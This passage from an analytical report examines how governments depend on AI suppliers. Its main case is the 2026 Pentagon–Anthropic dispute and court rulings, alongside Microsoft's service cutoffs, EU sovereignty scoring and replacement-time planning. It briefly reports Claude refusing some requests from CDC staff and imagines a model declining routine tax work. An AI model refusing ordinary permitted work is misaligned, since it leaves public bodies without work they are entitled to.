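Auditors sometimes report on programmes that work. The inspector general's review of the 2026 tax season noted progress on both the Zero Paper Initiative and the automation of amended returns, according to FedScoop. In the 2025 season, the IRS processed more returns than in 2024 and beat its target for answering calls. The French pool search also seems to have paid for itself. These results count against the view that automated administration generally ends like Robodebt. The IRS results are limited evidence, though, because the agency still had over 70 per cent of its staff and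 its managers had exempted critical filing jobs from the early cuts. They also don't show how the agency would manage if the software stopped working.

The Royal Commission recommended a public body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Each year, this body could draw 20 programmes at random from the government's list of systems, including those nobody had complained about, and publish both good and bad results. This could avoid much of the selection problem.

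## Cases in which a supplier limited or withdrew a system

In 2026 the US defence department ordered its staff to stop using Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, after the two sides disagreed about what the military could do with it. Anthropic sued, and the emails, memos and declarations filed in court are an unusually full record of the dispute. They show what a government does when it falls out with the company that supplies its AI, which an audit of working programmes would not show.

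### Two uses in dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding. That autumn the department asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

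Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had called the company's concerns "understandable" when they met two days earlier, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

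The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The best evidence for such a veto comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. If so, an officer might have had to phone the company in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two restrictions. A government may reasonably refuse such terms in any case, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

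Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It supplied a finished model, and once the model was running on the department's systems, the company could not see what users typed, alter the model or switch it off. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The department and its cloud providers reduce this risk by testing every new version before approving it. Tests can still miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

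Training can limit what a model does even if the supplier has no connection to the customer's computers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then arranged more suitable access. A tax office could have similar trouble if a model declined to draft a bailiff's notice because it read like a threat. The office would have to write the notice itself, find another model, or get the supplier to change the existing one.

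### Hours to punish, months to replace

The main dates come from Lin's ruling, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
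| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | Lin suspends Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures before her were illegal |
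| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by 2 to 1 |
| By 5 October | The department confirms that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Some civilian agencies cut Claude off almost at once. On 27 February the General Services Administration removed it from the platform it uses to offer AI models to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its own staff's access. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do this before disabling Claude. The instruction suggests that the department had no complete list of the work that relied on it.

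The punishment was large compared with the contract. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and over 100 business customers asked what might happen to them if they stayed with the company. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to treat Anthropic's services as essential to national security and force the company to provide them without restrictions.

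Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same announcement, told it to keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. The government showed despotic power over Anthropic by imposing penalties without the hearing that normally comes first. But it also had to keep using Claude, because it could not do all of its work without it. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the military had used Claude to support operations against Iran and was still using it after the designation.

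People who worked with the military expected replacement to be slow. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Military Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained instructions and workflows that its developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool. Some officials went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, so they could still do part of the work without Claude, but more slowly. Others delayed the change, hoping the dispute would end.

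Many of these people spoke anonymously and preferred Claude to its rivals, so they may have exaggerated the difficulty. But Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also made allowances for that difficulty. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* describes a memo in which she permitted exemptions for "mission-critical activities" where "no viable alternative exists". Units seeking one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Davies prioritised removing Claude from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence.

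The department stopped using Anthropic's AI sooner than Saunders expected but later than it had planned. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the classified work was about to move. A spokesperson then confirmed that all use had ceased, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department had aimed to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, according to a BBC report relayed by the South Korean outlet iNews24. The department finished just over seven months after Trump's order and about five weeks after its target.

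The seven months are the time it took to stop using Claude, and replacing it may take longer. An official who now searches a dataset by hand has stopped using Claude but has nothing equally fast in its place. To measure replacement, the department would have to compare the speed and accuracy of the same tasks before and after it stopped using Claude.

The conditions for replacing Claude were also fairly easy. The supplier offered to help, the old system kept running in the meantime, and the department could turn to Google, xAI and OpenAI. On the other hand, a tax office would not need approval to handle military secrets, and any large organisation would phase out an important system gradually. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the department could not replace Claude immediately, but it doesn't show that the department could not replace it at all.

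### Two courts and two statutes

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the statute before her, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin's ruling concerned the punishment, and she stressed that the department remained free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

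The second designation rested on a different statute, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that in September the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

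The majority's reading could apply to many developers besides Anthropic, because developers routinely train models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, warning that the decision would discourage companies from building in safeguards. They also pointed to the department's continuing interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, a government that punishes a supplier may weaken its own infrastructural power by losing that company's next model and making other companies more reluctant to work with the government. Punishing a supplier could also strengthen that power if rivals see an opportunity and accept the government's terms.

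Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in place.

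### When the supplier acts first

Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, was able to switch off services that a military was using. In August 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. He said the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He also said the reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's data. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

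Microsoft could do this because the services ran in its own data centres, whereas Anthropic had handed over a finished model. Where the software runs matters more here than how sophisticated it is. A ministry that calculates tax bills with a simple spreadsheet in a supplier's cloud could lose access overnight, while one with an advanced model on its own computers could keep using it throughout a dispute. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved its recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article. A customer that can move its files this quickly is less dependent on its supplier than its contract might suggest, although moving recordings is easier than rebuilding the tools that search them.

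The other well-known Microsoft case is disputed. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services.

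In both accounts, Khan lost access and the court as a whole did not. It is unclear from them who made the decision, which matters for assessing supplier dependence. If Microsoft cut him off, a foreign government had reached one of the court's officials through the court's supplier. If the court did it to protect its other user accounts, the threat of sanctions was enough to make it act. Khan could get a new email address in minutes, but moving all the court's evidence and case files would take much longer. Handelsblatt, a German newspaper, reported in October 2025 that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package.

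AI developers may also withdraw systems for safety reasons, without any dispute with a customer. In September 2026 OpenAI paused some uses of its most capable models, including operating other software. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after its launch may be another example. It is not known whether either event interrupted a public service. An agency might have lost a tool for a few days without announcing it, and inventories of government AI don't normally record interruptions.

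### Scores for sovereignty

The European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 to help EU institutions choose cloud services. It assesses a service on eight objectives, which cover ownership and strategy, law, data and AI, operations, the supply chain, technology, security, and the environment. For each objective, the service gets one of five levels:

| Level | Meaning, roughly |
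|---|---|
| 0 | Companies outside the EU have exclusive control |
| 1 | EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce |
| 2 | EU law applies and is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain |
| 3 | EU organisations have substantial influence, and foreign control is marginal |
| 4 | The EU has full control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

The Commission also calculates an overall score:

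sovereignty score = sum of (points earned ÷ points available) × weight, over the eight objectives

The supply chain has the largest weight, at 20 per cent, while law and jurisdiction count for 10 per cent. A service could earn nothing for law because a foreign government can order it to stop, yet still score 90 per cent by earning full marks on everything else. To deal with this, the Commission lets buyers set a minimum level for each objective and reject any service that misses one. Like multiplication in Soifer's formula, the minimum prevents a high average from making up for a fatal weakness.

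*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions about who controls the computers in a country: whether it has data centres suited to AI, which country the companies that own them come from, and who designed the chips. A large data centre in a country might belong to an American company and contain only American-designed chips. The country's government would still have some influence, since its police and courts can reach the building, but they could not make the owner's head office provide the next model.

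Both measures treat dependence mainly as a matter of nationality. The United States would score very well on either, since Anthropic is American and the country has plenty of domestic computing power, but its defence department needed seven months to stop using one domestic company's product. A European ministry could have the same trouble if a supplier from its own capital went bankrupt. Sovereignty scores help judge the risk that a foreign government will interfere, but they don't measure how well a government would cope if the supplier left for any other reason.

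*Digital Era Governance* (Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues, 2006) examined bargaining power by comparing government computing in Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. It found that governments tended to do worse where the IT industry was more powerful relative to the state. Britain, which had concentrated its contracts in a few very large suppliers, did badly, and the Netherlands did much better.

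One explanation is that a government that outsources all its computing loses the people who could tell a good bid from a bad one. The cause could also run the other way, because a ministry with a poor computing department has more reason to hire a large company. Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations, and much of the comparison rests on the researchers' judgement. The finding also predates language models, but a tax office still needs at least a few people who can see what is wrong with a proposal.

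### Replacement time and tested fallback

Replacement time measures dependence more directly than nationality or market share. For a tax office, it should run from the day the ministry decides to replace a system until the new one handles the same cases at least as accurately. That includes signing a contract, getting security approval, moving the records, rewriting the instructions and training the staff. The useful figure is the part that the supplier's notice doesn't cover:

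gap = replacement time − notice

For the American defence department, the gap was about one month (7 − 6), which it covered by continuing to use Claude. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw the model without notice, the gap would have been seven months. Suppose a shop-tax ministry needs nine months to replace its billing system and is entitled to three months' notice under its contract. It would have to work without one for six months, or 26 weeks. At the rates in the invented withdrawal trial, each district office would issue 350 correct bills a week by hand instead of 900, and would fall behind by 14,300 bills (550 × 26).

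Managers could estimate replacement time more accurately by moving one district to a different system and timing the process than by relying on a supplier's brochure. This would cost money, but it might also reveal instructions to the model whose purpose nobody remembers, such as one written three years ago to ignore the north entrance of a market hall.

A fallback is what the office would use while the system is unavailable, such as valuers with paper files, an older program or a second company's model. Most large organisations have a written plan for this. A tested fallback is one that staff have used on real cases, and the ministry should publish the date of the last test, the share of cases that staff finished on time and the share they got right. A test during a quiet period proves little about how the fallback would perform in the week when all the bills are due. The office can simulate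 that week more safely by giving staff a large batch of copied cases and the normal deadline.

A second model needs its own test because it may respond differently to the same instructions. One contractor told Military Times that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to a repeated query. The ministry could send one appeal in 50 to the second model every week and have an official compare the two answers. It should also check that the two suppliers don't rent their computers from the same cloud company, since one failure could then stop both.

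### The case for renting

A government that rents AI isn't necessarily worse off than one that owns it, partly because suppliers compete. When the defence department fell out with Anthropic, it had several rivals to turn to, while a ministry with its own unique system might have had none. A company that knows it can be replaced also has a reason to offer a fair price and fix faults quickly. To be able to switch, a ministry needs the right to export its records in a format that other suppliers can read, and staff who know how to do it. It also helps to approve a second supplier in advance, because a rival that needs 18 months to get certified is little help in a crisis.

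Competition among suppliers helps a government less if they all refuse the same task. That may be good when the task is mass surveillance, but it would be a nuisance if no available model would read tax files that mention a crime. If the government couldn't persuade any supplier to make an exception, it might have to assign the work to people.

A government can also guard against withdrawal by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to download. The ministry can keep a copy on its own machines, and the developer can't take it back. The model may be less capable than the best rented one and will not improve by itself. The ministry also has to buy chips, protect the machines and pay people to run them. But a good two-year-old model could probably still sort appeals by subject or draft a routine letter.

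Building a system from scratch can use up more of a government's capacity than it saves. Suppose the tax ministry has 30 good technical staff and assigns 20 of them to build its own AI. For three years, only 10 people maintain the land register, check the existing software and answer questions from the valuers. If the project fails, the ministry will have neglected its records and will still have to rent a system. Even if it succeeds, the ministry may depend on five engineers who understand the system and could easily find jobs at a bank. A government can also be stuck with a system it owns, as Denmark was with EFI.

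The defence department is too large to be a good guide for a small country, which may not have 30 such people in its whole administration. A small country would probably do better to rent a model, keep its valuers in practice, and run a modest open-weight model alongside the rented one. Staff could have the modest model handle a few hundred appeals each month to learn how many more they would have to decide themselves if the supplier withdrew.
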